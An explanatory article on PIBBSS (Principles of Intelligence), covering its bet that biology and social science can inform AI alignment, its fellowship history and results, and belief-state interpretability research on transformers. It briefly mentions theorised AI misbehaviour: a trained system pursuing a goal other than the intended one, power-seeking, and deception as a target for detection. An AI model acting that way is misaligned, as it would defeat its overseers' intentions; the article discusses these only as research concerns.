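# PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligence): bringing biological and social sciences to AI alignment

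## What PIBBSS is and the idea behind it

PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, is a non-profit that brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics, economics and philosophy into work on AI alignment. Nora Ammann and a colleague who publishes as TJ founded it in 2021. Its best-known programme is a three-month summer fellowship that pairs each fellow, usually at PhD or postdoctoral level, with a mentor who already works on alignment. PIBBSS has also paid and supported more established researchers, called affiliates, for six to twelve months at a time. The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship keeps the old name.

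AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their designers and users intend. In *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview from her time as director, Ammann explained that a combination of three things worries her: AI systems are growing more capable, people are handing them more consequential decisions, and nobody knows how to make them reliably do what people want.

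### Studying systems that do not exist yet

Scientists normally learn by testing hypotheses, and engineers by building something, watching it fail and rebuilding it. Neither method works well for the most advanced future AI, because those systems do not exist yet and trial and error with a very powerful system could do serious harm before anyone learned from the errors. Ammann calls this the problem of epistemic access.

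She builds on this by imagining a space of every possible form of intelligent behaviour. Today's machine-learning systems occupy one patch of it, and she describes alignment as learning to move through the space safely. Many researchers work at the edge of the known patch. They experiment with current models to find out how the models go wrong, and expect some of the lessons to hold for later ones. Most prosaic alignment, which is alignment work on the kind of machine-learning systems built today, takes this approach. It depends on future systems resembling present ones in the ways that matter.

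Others begin with an idealised rational agent, borrowed from decision theory or economics, and work out what it would do as its abilities grow without limit. Much of agent foundations, the theoretical work on what agents, goals and rational decisions are, takes this approach, as do the classic arguments that a powerful agent would seek power and resources whatever its final goal. These researchers assume that very capable systems will come close to the ideal, or at least that the ideal is a sensible place to start. However, it is hard to find anything in the world to check the theory against.

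PIBBSS is betting that studying intelligent behaviour in natural systems can help make AI safe. Brains, evolving populations, markets and institutions already exist, and whole disciplines have studied how they work for decades. They can serve as stand-ins for future AI, much as today's models do for researchers who experiment on them. Ammann deliberately calls this a "bet" because nobody can know beforehand whether an approach will work, and she argues for diversifying across several, as an investor would.

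Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who helped the founders set out their reasoning in 2021, illustrated it with the question of how anyone could study aliens scientifically. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum takes up this question in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*. Since he has no aliens to observe, he looks at the animals he does have and asks what natural selection would impose on life anywhere. He argues that evolution constrains function far more than form. The details of where a creature lives affect whether it has fins or wings much more than they affect its need to obtain energy and escape predators. We should therefore be able to answer "How would aliens behave?" more precisely than "What would aliens look like?"

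Applied to AI, the example suggests that we can learn little from natural systems about a future machine's architecture and more about its behaviour, such as how it responds to competition or selection pressure. But Kershenbaum can reasonably assume that natural selection operates on other planets, and alignment researchers can't make the same assumption about AI. Training runs, engineering decisions and commercial rivalry will shape future AI systems, and these also favour some designs over others, though by different mechanisms. How much of his argument applies to AI depends on how closely those mechanisms resemble natural selection, which is the kind of question PIBBSS wants people to research.

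### What the bet assumes

The example rests on Ammann's view that intelligent behaviour is a real phenomenon in the world, governed by principles that hold at least partly across different materials and scales. Partial overlap is enough for her purposes. She expects large differences between a brain and a market, and thinks researchers can learn from where a comparison fails as well as where it succeeds.

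Ammann draws on *The Sciences of the Artificial*, by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, to explain when a comparison between systems is useful. Simon observed that systems with different internal structures can do the same job in the same surroundings. Maxwell's equations describe electricity from the early nuclear station at Shippingport as well as electricity from a coal plant or a windmill, so one does not "simulate" the other. Ammann concludes that the systems must be functionally equivalent in the respect under study, and that it must be possible to explain their behaviour without the details of how each is built.

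Electricity meets both conditions, and physicists can prove it with equations they have tested for over a century. Ammann holds that intelligent behaviour is an equally robust abstraction. But nobody has equations for intelligent behaviour, so the comparison still rests on a hope about what research will find. Someone who doubts that intelligence has general principles, and sees it as a loose family of unrelated tricks, has little reason to take the bet.

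Ammann does not define intelligence either. In the interview she said she could find no clear line between the systems that people call intelligent and the rest. An economy allocates resources, a task she would do badly herself. A single cell grows into an organism with every part in its place. Both seem to her to do systematic work, and she wants to know how they do it and whether they do it in similar ways.

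The biologist Michael Levin, whose laboratory she holds up as the best example of such research, does have a working definition of intelligence as some degree of competence at reaching a goal despite changing circumstances and new disturbances. On that view, the cells of an embryo, which can often reach the right anatomy after an experimenter disturbs them, count as a collective intelligence with a body plan as its goal. The definition is useful because experimenters can apply it by disturbing a system and checking whether it still reaches its goal. This line of work has continued to grow outside the alignment community. Pezzulo and Levin (2026) describe a field called Diverse Intelligence, which spans cognitive science, molecular biology, genetics and robotics and covers organisms, artificial systems and cyborgs. The field's existence makes the premise of the bet more respectable, but it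 doesn't show that the findings will help anyone build a safe AI system.

### From analogy to research

At the least, an analogy can prompt a new question. It is more useful when researchers understand one system much better than another, because the first can then suggest where to look in the second. For example, what biologists know about genetic evolution can guide the study of how cultures evolve. Analogies can also suggest designs and warn of problems. Ammann's example is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Firms optimise for profit, yet markets still deliver a good deal that people value. If machine-learning systems resemble markets in this respect, then whatever keeps markets partly in line with what people value, including policies against monopoly, might have a counterpart in training.

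Ammann's favourite biological example is cancer. The cells in a body mostly serve the body, but in cancer some of them become disconnected from the larger system and begin to act against it. Firms and their employees face a similar problem. Game theory describes how agents on one level deal with one another, and Ammann would like a "vertical" counterpart for agents nested inside other agents. The problem of nested agents bears directly on a well-known worry in alignment, that a training process aimed at one goal might produce a system that pursues another. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already explained that worry by comparing it to evolution, in which natural selection favoured the spread of genes but produced humans who want many other things.

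One of the first project proposals, which PIBBSS credited to the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, shows how such a comparison might be turned into research. Ecologists have long asked why the tropics hold so many species, and some think the answer involves how much energy flows through an ecosystem. In energy-rich rainforests, many organisms get their energy in relatively simple ways. Where energy is scarce, there are fewer species, and several of them are more versatile at finding food. Alignment researchers, meanwhile, were debating whether advanced AI would arrive as general-purpose agents or as an ecosystem of specialised services. The proposal was to check whether the ecological pattern holds in deserts, mountains and seas, then whether existing models of energy flow explain it, and finally whether plentiful computing power or strong economic incentives might similarly push AI towards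 specialised services. The step from calories to computing power is the weak one, but it comes after work that an ecologist could evaluate independently.

Few people can do all of this. The researcher needs to know both the source field and alignment in detail, notice which concepts the two might share, and follow the comparison far enough to find where it fails. Ammann calls this whole process epistemic translation. Shimi cited Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher who more or less taught himself neuroscience, as an exception; most other alignment researchers do not have the time. Specialists in other fields know their subjects but have seldom heard of alignment, and their careers give them no reason to take it up. PIBBSS exists to fill that gap by paying these specialists to work with someone who knows alignment.

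In 2022 Ammann and TJ drew up a research map from conversations with mentors about their interdisciplinary interests. It has six clusters. The labels are broad, and the early project proposals and Ammann's interview give an idea of the questions that might fall under each:

- **Understanding and Interpreting Minds and Cognition.** Neuroscientists have spent decades developing methods for studying densely connected networks. Some of these may help with interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a trained neural network and why.
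- **Safe Interfaces to Human Preferences.** People learn from praise and blame in ways that reinforcement learning, the standard theory of learning from reward, may not capture. An AI system that learns from human feedback could inherit the error.
- **Processes of Knowledge Production and Reflection.** Languages admit new words and concepts yet stay stable enough for speakers to coordinate. What governs the balance, and do language models disturb it?
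- **Social and Economic Coordination.** Economists ask why firms have boundaries at all when they could hire a contractor for each task.
- **Evolutionary Selection for X**, where X can be any trait. Biologists disagree over whether organisms are robust because selection favoured robustness or because robust designs are simply common. The answer might affect how engineers search for robust AI models.
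- **Information and Goals in Autonomous Behavior.** Temperature was once a confused notion and is now something a thermometer measures. Could agency go the same way?

### The danger of misleading analogies

The obvious objection is that this kind of reasoning leads people astray. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Ammann for Cognitive Revolution, told her that he tries to avoid analogies when studying current AI systems because he finds they confuse more often than they help. In a prominent case within alignment, some forecasters had used facts about biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate when advanced AI would arrive, and the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole method. Shimi himself cited that dispute in 2021 as an example of what the fellowship could get wrong. He also conceded that a deep analogy and a shallow one can look alike until someone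 has put in a lot of work, and that specialists from distant fields may talk past each other.

The organisers reply that disanalogies are part of the subject, and that researchers must track them as carefully as the similarities. Ammann thinks an analogy can only begin an investigation, and eventually needs the support of an experiment or a formal model. The fellowship is supposed to help with this, since a biologist should notice when a borrowed concept has lost its meaning, and an alignment researcher should notice when the result has no bearing on AI. Mentors also propose the projects, so each one starts with someone in alignment who thinks the answer would be worth having.

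Ammann also told Labenz that any single stand-in deserves suspicion, but that confidence in a point should rise when several stand-ins converge on it. This reasoning is sound only if the stand-ins don't all mislead for the same reason. Natural selection produced both brains and ecosystems, and markets and governments consist of people with such brains. If they agree, it may be because they share an origin that AI systems lack. Comparisons with physical systems, or with trained networks themselves, would be a more independent check.

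A harder problem is that nobody can list the ways an economy differs from an AI system that does not exist yet. Researchers can only do this for existing systems, which brings back part of the access problem that the bet was meant to get around. Ammann answers that the approach is also useful for current systems, where researchers can test its suggestions. She also points out that researchers who avoid explicit analogies still rely on implicit ones. The human mind evolved to notice events at certain sizes and speeds, and people use human concepts by default. If a future AI behaves in a sufficiently alien way, they might not notice what it is doing. Having more comparisons to draw on gives some protection against that.

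### History, leadership and current programmes

Ammann came to the project from complex systems, philosophy of science and political philosophy, according to her profile page, Foresight Institute's *Nora Ammann*. While running PIBBSS, she was also an affiliate of a research group on the alignment of complex systems at Charles University in Prague. The university's Center for Theoretical Study helped organise the first fellowship, as did existential-risk initiatives in Switzerland and at Stanford. The public introduction to the fellowship appeared on 18 December 2021, according to GreaterWrong's *PIBBSS*, an index of posts about the organisation. The first cohort started the following summer, so some accounts give 2022 as the founding year. A call for affiliates followed in October 2023.

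On 1 July 2024, Nora Ammann announced that she was stepping down as director to join the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious, high-risk research. Lucas Teixeira and Dušan Nešić took over as a joint executive team. Nešić continued to run operations, as he had for about two years. Teixeira, who had joined some eight months earlier to manage research with the affiliates, became head of research. At the same time, PIBBSS set up a board with Ammann, Tan Zhi Xuan, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Goldhaber and Gabriel Weil as members. No later change of leadership is on record, though the division of duties may have shifted since.

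The emphasis moved toward basic science under the new team. Teixeira and colleagues argued in *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* (2024) that AI safety has too little basic science to support a convincing safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe. They wanted basic scientists, applied researchers and people in governance to work together, with such a case as the practical goal. A fundraising page, Manifund's *PIBBSS affiliate program funding 6 months 6 affiliates or more*, also puts "foundational scientific contributions" at the centre of the mission. PIBBSS still wants to attract natural and social scientists, but the parallel between natural and artificial intelligence is no longer the only reason.

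The change of name may reflect this shift, since "Principles of Intelligence" drops the reference to biological and social systems, but the organisation's notices don't include a reason. The exact date of the change is unclear. An April 2025 grant record, Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*, still uses the old name in full, and by January 2026 the organisation was advertising as "PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS".

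Its programmes for 2026 were these:

- The PIBBSS Fellowship, scheduled for June to September in London.
- Two-year postdoctoral posts at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, on the mathematics of interpretability. Topics include tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, and methods from physics for describing a large network at successively coarser scales.
- The Iliad Fellowship, three months of mentored research in London from June to August, which PIBBSS runs with Iliad, an organisation for mathematical work on alignment. Principles of Intelligence's *Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* presents it as a successor to a research residency that the two piloted together. Iliad's month-long taught course, the Iliad Intensive, grew out of the same pilot and selects for ability in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science.

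## The fellowship and its own reports

Nearly all public information about how well the fellowship works comes from the people who run it. They published a retrospective after each of the first three summers, from 2022 to 2024, and were fairly open about what went wrong.

### Getting a place

Applicants send a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words, and can include samples of past work. They don't need a project in mind. In its call for the winter 2026 programme, PIBBSS describes several rounds of interviews in which applicants discuss their interests, develop a proposal and find a mentor. People without the usual academic credentials can apply if they have comparable research experience.

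In 2022 PIBBSS also set a work task before the interviews. It received 121 applications, gave tasks to about 60 people, interviewed about 40 and filled 20 fellowship places. It does not seem to have published the same figures for later years. Dušan Nešić, who runs operations, wrote in 2024 that applications had grown, but that the number passing the first stage had stayed the same for two years because the organisers had raised their standards.

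Nešić was answering a criticism that Ryan Kidd made in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). Kidd helps run MATS, another programme that pairs new researchers with alignment mentors, and had just given PIBBSS $25,000. One of his reservations was about selection, though he admitted that he hadn't examined the process. MATS had found it hard to choose applicants and mentors, and he suspected that choosing a portfolio of speculative research was hard too. He urged PIBBSS to publish how it selects people and sets research priorities, so that others could suggest improvements. Clem von Stengel, who had led the fellowship that summer, agreed that this was important and that PIBBSS didn't do it very well. Von Stengel also wanted people outside AI safety to have a say, since much of the work is basic research that other academics can judge.

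Nešić replied that board members, alumni, former mentors and others who know PIBBSS well first read the CVs and letters. Applicants who pass this stage write a research proposal and do an exercise in consolidating existing research. Interviews and matching with mentors follow, and then the final decision. He thought the system worked at the fellowship's current size but would have to become more robust if the programme grew. To select affiliates, PIBBSS relies on a proven research record. It finds most candidates through personal recommendations and a few small public rounds.

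From this, applicants can learn who will read their work and in what order, but not what the readers look for or whether the people they rated highly went on to do better research. The criteria matter a good deal for a programme that wants unusual people. A recent PIBBSS mentor argued in the same discussion that taking the top tenth of applicants by competence makes a programme less likely to get the most diverse intellectual backgrounds, and that PIBBSS probably accepts some people whom MATS would turn down. If so, stricter selection could work against the fellowship's purpose, depending on the criteria.

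### From reading group to symposium

Fellows start preparing before the three months begin. In 2022 they spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk. The winter 2026 programme has a remote reading group, according to *PIBBSS Fellowship 2026-2027 ($3,000 stipend)* (Ogar, 2026), a listing for prospective applicants. Many fellows need the introduction. Of the 20 in 2022, six had almost no exposure to AI risk beforehand, ten knew of it but had not taken part in technical discussions, and only four had technical experience.

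The programme then opens with a retreat. The 2022 cohort met outside Oxford for lectures on information theory and reinforcement learning, talks on why powerful AI might be dangerous, and sessions on telling good analogies from bad ones. At a second retreat near Prague, a few weeks before the end, fellows presented unfinished work for feedback. They also practised "double crux", a technique in which two people who disagree look for an underlying belief that would change both their minds if it turned out to be wrong. One disagreement they tried it on was whether representations play a different kind of role in human cognition than in the cognition of cells.

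Between retreats, each fellow works full-time on a project with a mentor. The organisers give feedback and invite speakers from inside and outside alignment, including Michael Levin and the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In 2023, a few fellows worked without a mentor. The organisers allowed this only when they liked the proposed research and had evidence that the fellow could work independently. They thought it turned out well, which is useful to know because the field is short of mentors.

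Since 2023 fellows have also had to report on their projects as they go. That year they wrote three reports, at the start, middle and end, covering the research goal, the plan, how the results might reduce risk from AI, how the project might fail and their progress. The programme ends with a symposium where fellows present their work to the public. About 170 people attended the first one in 2023.

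The stipend was $3,000 a month in both 2022 and 2025. In 2025, fellows who had to relocate also received $1,000 a month for housing. For London in summer 2026, Principles of Intelligence offered $4,000 a month plus housing support. The Cape Town programme pays $3,000 but also covers accommodation, a return flight and meals at the office on workdays. Affiliates earn between $6,000 and $10,000 a month, according to the Principles of Intelligence home page.

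### How the cohorts changed

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Where fellows worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 20 | 14 | Mostly remote, with an optional office in Prague |
| Summer 2023 | 18 | 11 | Remote at first, then six weeks in Prague |
| Summer 2024 | 12 | At least 9 | Three months in London |
| Summer 2025 | Perhaps 23 | Not published | Berkeley or London, undecided when applications opened |
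| Summer 2026 | Not published | Not published | London |
| Winter 2026–27 | About 20 planned | Not published | Cape Town |

After the 2022 fellowship, the organisers concluded that fellows were making progress but not writing enough of it down for others to read, so in 2023 they introduced the project reports and the symposium. They also brought everyone to Prague for the second half of the programme. In *Retrospective*, their account of the 2023 programme, Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić credited the time together with improving both the research and the fellows' understanding of AI risk. Running the programme took the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, plus some outside help.

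In 2024 the fellowship moved to LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers in London, and fellows stayed for the full three months. PIBBSS gave convenience and closer contact with other AI safety researchers as its reasons. It also hired von Stengel as a dedicated programme director. A tight budget forced the organisers to drop the closing retreat, and they later found that they had underestimated its value in giving the programme a clean ending. Despite the shared office, they also wanted better cohesion within the cohort the following year.

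One of the 12 fellows listed for 2024 was part-time, and another was a journalist preparing to write about AI safety for a wider audience. The organisers didn't explain why the cohort was smaller than in earlier years, but the budget may have been one reason.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended three grants totalling $1,686,290 for the 2025 fellowship, according to Longterm Wiki. With support from the Cooperative AI Foundation, PIBBSS added a track for up to six of that year's fellows on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. The fellowship had found social scientists hard to recruit, and the track suited political scientists, behavioural economists and anthropologists. To widen the search further, the organisers offered $300 to anyone who referred a successful applicant.

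There seems to be no public retrospective for 2025 or for summer 2026, but running totals suggest that there were roughly 23 fellows in 2025. PIBBSS had supported around 50 fellows before summer 2025, which matches the sum of the first three cohorts, and by February 2026 the home page of Principles of Intelligence gave a total of 73 alumni, though this might include people from other programmes. The organisation still gave the figure as 73 when it advertised the winter fellowship, so it had probably not yet counted the summer 2026 cohort.

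The first winter cohort was due to start in Cape Town in November 2026 and finish in February 2027. PIBBSS planned to make its final decisions by mid-September, so the fellows should now be a few weeks into their projects, but it does not appear to have confirmed publicly that they started. In its call, PIBBSS gave no reason for choosing Cape Town, but one likely reason is that a similar programme had just succeeded there. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, a local group called AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship for ten people that ended in April 2026. Principles of Intelligence was a partner, and the local group built on PIBBSS's method. The fellowship accepted about one applicant in a hundred.

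### What the organisers found in 2022

After the first summer, the organisers judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. They also believed that 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment, and that the fellowship had made a significant difference to what 12 fellows did. Some had changed research direction or taken new jobs. The summer also led to three to five long-term collaborations between fellows and mentors.

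Results differed by type of research. About eleven fellows worked on agent foundations, the alignment of complex systems, or digital minds and brain-inspired alignment. Roughly half of these projects gained momentum, and the organisers considered these areas the most consistent. Another five or so fellows tried to bring ideas from fields such as cognitive science and evolutionary biology to the foundations of prosaic alignment. A few did well, but results were less predictable, and by the end mentors were less excited about this group than about the others. The organisers did not give a success rate for the prosaic projects, so the size of the gap is unclear.

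They attribute this to vocabulary. A philosopher who studies decision theory can move into agent foundations and keep most of their concepts, because the two fields ask many of the same questions. PIBBSS only had to steer such people towards the questions that mattered most for alignment. Prosaic alignment required much more translation. Before an evolutionary biologist can apply a result to deep learning, someone has to work out what in a training run corresponds to a gene, a generation or a selection pressure, and the existing comparisons were not detailed enough for that. Most fellows also lacked the machine-learning knowledge to work it out themselves, and the organisers admitted they had not taught enough of it. The prosaic projects that succeeded tended to have fellows who already knew machine learning.

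The explanation is plausible, but it is awkward for the PIBBSS bet. Transfer worked best between fields that already had the most in common, and worst in the area closest to the AI systems people build. The organisers noted that progress in the areas where it worked best helps alignment mostly indirectly. Only about five fellows worked on the prosaic foundations projects, so a few individuals might explain much of the pattern. Still, the organisers took it seriously enough to plan more teaching in machine learning and to give more weight to previous experience when choosing fellows for prosaic projects.

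PIBBSS was also unhappy with how little the first cohort had published by the end of the summer, and suspected that academic careers were partly to blame. Young researchers need papers, which take a long time, and gain little from posting early results on a forum where alignment researchers could discuss them. When a reader asked why the retrospective didn't link to the projects it praised, PIBBSS replied that some teams had submitted papers or were still working, others worried about releasing hazardous information, and some projects were meant mainly to inform the mentor's own research. These reasons are respectable, but outsiders still had very little they could check.

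Recruitment from the theoretical social sciences was another weakness. The 20 fellows included about five philosophers, four neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, four people from physics and complex systems, and two economists. The organisers had hoped for more applicants from legal and political theory, institutional economics and sociology, and called their absence a missed opportunity. The founding idea had always included markets and institutions as well as brains and ecosystems, so a large part of it went untested.

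### Later results

The 2023 fellows had, on average, about three years more research experience than the 2022 fellows. Ammann and Nešić were considerably more excited about their output, and thought the fellowship had led more people into AI risk research than in 2022. Fellows went on to teach university courses on AI safety, join other safety organisations and programmes, and become PIBBSS affiliates. This time the organisers published a list of the projects, including one for which the fellow had submitted no written work. Natural systems again got most of the attention, though one fellow, Gabriel Weil, was a law professor.

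In testimonials, one fellow counted about ten new actual or potential collaborators, and another had written most of a paper of more than 70 pages in the Prague office. A third had learned that methods from computational neuroscience do not carry over directly to artificial networks, and that some might be useless for interpretability. This is more informative than most of the praise because it bears on PIBBSS's premise that other fields can contribute to AI alignment, and because the fellow had to do the work to find it out.

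The organisers changed the programme and recruited more experienced people in the same year, so the better research doesn't necessarily show that the reports and symposium worked. Ammann was less satisfied than the 2023 retrospective suggests. In a 2024 reply to Kidd, she wrote that after two years she "wasn't entirely happy" with the concrete research outputs, and that theoretical projects in particular often lacked contact with experiments.

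By 2024 more of the projects involved present-day machine-learning systems, and PIBBSS reported that more of the work was ready for publication. The two trends may be connected. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, by the organiser of a comparable programme, notes that fellowships like PIBBSS produce papers mostly from projects with an empirical core. Experienced fellows probably helped too, such as Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, who used the summer to begin applying his mathematics to AI safety and was considering supervising PhD students in the field. PIBBSS also quoted a mentor who considered one result "a 70th percentile paper" in mechanistic interpretability, which is respectable for someone new to the subject but not a breakthrough.

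### Mentor surveys and missing comparisons

Mentors are in a good position to judge the fellowship, because they know alignment and could have spent the time on something else. In 2022, eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, and six of those eight said it was better. The mentors valued new perspectives on their own research, possible collaborators and the results.

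But four of the 14 mentors did not answer. Even if all four were disappointed, a majority of mentors (8 of 14, or 57 percent) thought their time at least equally well spent. If all four were satisfied, the share was 12 of 14, or 86 percent. The share who thought their time strictly better spent was between 43 and 71 percent. People who enjoyed a programme may be more inclined to fill in its survey, which would put the true figures towards the lower end. However, one mentor, Peter Eckersley, died near the end of the summer, so at least one missing answer may have nothing to do with satisfaction.

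The later surveys don't show whether mentors became more satisfied over time. For 2023, Ammann and Nešić reported that mentors overall found the fellowship a good use of their time, but they quoted mentors and gave no figures. In 2024, 6 of 8 mentors rated their project's outcome 7 out of 10 or higher, and 8 of 9 said they were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again. Most also rated the mentoring as more useful than their typical work. These are good scores, but the questions differ from those of 2022, and the organisers didn't say how many mentors there were in total.

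The organisers judged most of the rest themselves, including which progress was interesting and which fellows had changed course. They had reasons to be generous, since in 2022 they were applying for money to run the programme again. The 2024 retrospective ends with an appeal for support and offers a fuller version only to funders. The organisers' admissions of failure are easier to believe, because they had little to gain from them.

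Alumni careers are easier for outsiders to check. Agustín Martinez Suñé, a computer scientist in the 2024 cohort, had been offered a postdoctoral post by the end of the programme and later took one at Oxford. Jan Kirchner moved from neuroscience to a research job at Anthropic and credits the fellowship with helping him switch. Weil says it gave him his start in AI safety, though he has since joined the PIBBSS board.

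The headline number of alumni is less informative. The home page describes all 73 as "placed" in government, AI safety labs and universities, but about that many people had completed the fellowship by then, and one of them was a journalist. The figure looks like a count of everyone who finished. Most fellows were academics when they arrived, so even a true count of alumni at universities would include people who went back to their old careers.

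The fellowship's effect depends on what its fellows would have done without it. The organisers based their 2022 estimate of 12 largely on how little many fellows had known about alignment beforehand. But all the fellows had chosen to apply to an alignment programme, and some might have entered the field anyway. Applicants who narrowly missed out would make a reasonable comparison group. PIBBSS interviewed about 20 people in 2022 who did not become fellows, and it could still ask them whether they now work on AI safety. It has not published any such comparison.

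## Research by fellows and affiliates

### The affiliate programme

PIBBSS started the affiliate programme because some research takes longer than a summer. The first affiliates started in January 2024, according to PIBBSS. In its original call, PIBBSS sought people with a strong record in their own field who already understood AI risk and could direct their own work. It expected to hire about four over six months, at $5,000 a month each. Affiliates had to write a report and attend a retreat every quarter. They got a call with an adviser about every two weeks, and money for conferences and computing power.

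The pay later rose, and by early 2026 PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* was also open to people with no experience in AI safety if they were committed to learning. PIBBSS had already taken on one such person, Fernando Rosas, a complexity scientist with more than 125 published papers. He said he had no idea how to get into the field until he went to a PIBBSS retreat in 2024.

Senior theorists often have little practice at running machine-learning experiments, so PIBBSS pairs them with research engineers. Lucas Teixeira filled this role for Adam Shai, a neuroscientist and PIBBSS affiliate, and PIBBSS says his help made Shai's experiments better and faster. PIBBSS estimates that an affiliate costs about $50,000 in total for six months.

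Affiliates usually bring their own ideas, but in an effort called Horizon Scanning, PIBBSS looks for the idea first. Its staff pick a field outside AI safety, explain the most useful parts to AI safety researchers, narrow the possibilities with people from both fields, and recruit affiliates to work on those that remain. Lauren Greenspan, who trained in high-energy physics, and the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob ran this search with Teixeira.

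One result was a 2025 programme on renormalization, a technique physicists use to leave out details that don't matter at the scale they care about. For example, an engineer can design a safe bridge without considering quantum effects. In its *Call for Collaboration*, PIBBSS invited researchers to find out whether something similar works for neural networks, which contain far too many numbers to inspect individually. The *Opportunity Space* sets out two lines of work, on how a network compresses its data as it learns and on how researchers could compress the network's activity into a description they understand. In the long run, PIBBSS hopes to find a scale at which a behaviour such as deception separates from the finer details. It left that for later, partly because researchers would first need a more precise definition of deception.

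PIBBSS had stopped actively enrolling affiliates by March 2026, although people could still send a general application. It did not seem to be winding the programme down, since it was also advertising that month for a fellowship director who would supervise both fellows and affiliates.

### Belief states in a small network

Shai's work is the best-known research to come out of the programme. It starts from the fact that a language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics and information theory, describes in general what a predictor has to keep track of to do this well. If a hidden process generates the text, a good predictor has to estimate which state the process is in. The predictor's belief state is the set of probabilities it gives to the hidden states, based on what it has seen so far.

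In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states inside transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. Their main test process, Mess3, has three hidden states. At each step it stays in the same state or moves to another, and emits the letter A, B or C. Each state makes a different letter more likely but not certain, so someone who sees only the letters can never be sure of the state.

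Suppose an observer knows the rules but hasn't seen any letters yet. By symmetry, each state has a probability of one third. Then an A appears. For each state, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the ways to end there while emitting an A. The process can stay in state 1 and emit an A (0.765), or arrive from state 2 (0.0425) or state 3 (0.0425). Multiplying their sum by one third, the probability of each starting state, gives 0.283 for state 1. The same calculation gives 0.025 for each of the other states. The three results add up to 0.333, the overall probability of an A, and dividing each of them by that total gives the new belief state.

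| Hidden state | Belief at the start | Probability of ending here and emitting A | Belief after A | Belief after A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.283 | 0.850 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.052 |

In symbols, the new belief is ηT(A) divided by the sum of its entries, where η is the row of old probabilities and T(A) is the grid of transition probabilities for the letter A. The last column shows why the history matters, since the observer favours state 2 after a B but still considers state 1 much more likely than state 3 because of the earlier A.

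Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the belief states for every possible sequence of letters produces a fractal. This let the researchers make a precise, unusual prediction before looking inside a network.

They trained a small transformer on the letters, without giving it the states. At each position, its residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to, held 64 numbers. The researchers knew the correct belief state for each sequence, so they used linear regression to fit b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the 64 numbers, b is the three probabilities in the belief state, and W and c are constants that are the same for every sequence. When they plotted the formula's output, the predicted fractal appeared.

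A regression with 64 numbers to choose from might find almost any shape, so the researchers fitted the formula on 20% of the data and found that it still worked on the other 80%. They also tried assigning the fractal's points to the wrong sequences, and the regression then put everything near the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

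The researchers used a second process to test whether the network tracked anything beyond its next prediction. This process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. The distances between belief states in the network matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The R² for distances based only on next-bit predictions was 0.31. The network was therefore keeping information for later predictions, though the researchers found the full pattern only when they combined activations from all layers.

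The processes were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens, while a language model's vocabulary has more than 50,000. Shai and colleagues had shown that the belief states were there, but didn't know how the network calculated them. A network also doesn't have to store them in this form. At a hackathon PIBBSS co-hosted, Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solved the second task without a linear map of this kind. At the same event, Keenan Pepper found the predicted geometry in recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one step at a time.

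PIBBSS contributed substantially to the original paper. It supported Shai and supplied the engineering, and Teixeira is a co-author. Another co-author, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had helped bring the physicist Paul Riechers into AI safety and later joined the PIBBSS board. The central idea came from the physics of information, in which Riechers and Sarah Marzen were already specialists. Although a neuroscientist led the work, the idea doesn't depend on any similarity between neural networks and brains. The paper is therefore good evidence for bringing in outside experts, but weaker evidence for PIBBSS's original bet that studying natural intelligence would help with AI alignment.

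### From toy processes to language models

Shai and Riechers later founded Simplex, a research organisation that develops this approach, according to MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*. One of the first problems it worked on was how a transformer could update beliefs, since belief updating goes one step at a time, while attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, works on all positions in parallel.

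Simplex (2025) worked out what the update would look like if a network could only add separate contributions from earlier positions. This restricted version predicts a different shape from the full fractal, and the researchers found approximately that shape after the first attention layer. They found it with a method that picks out the main directions of variation without using the correct beliefs, so the regression can't have created the shape. The researchers thank PIBBSS, among other supporters, in the underlying paper, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025).

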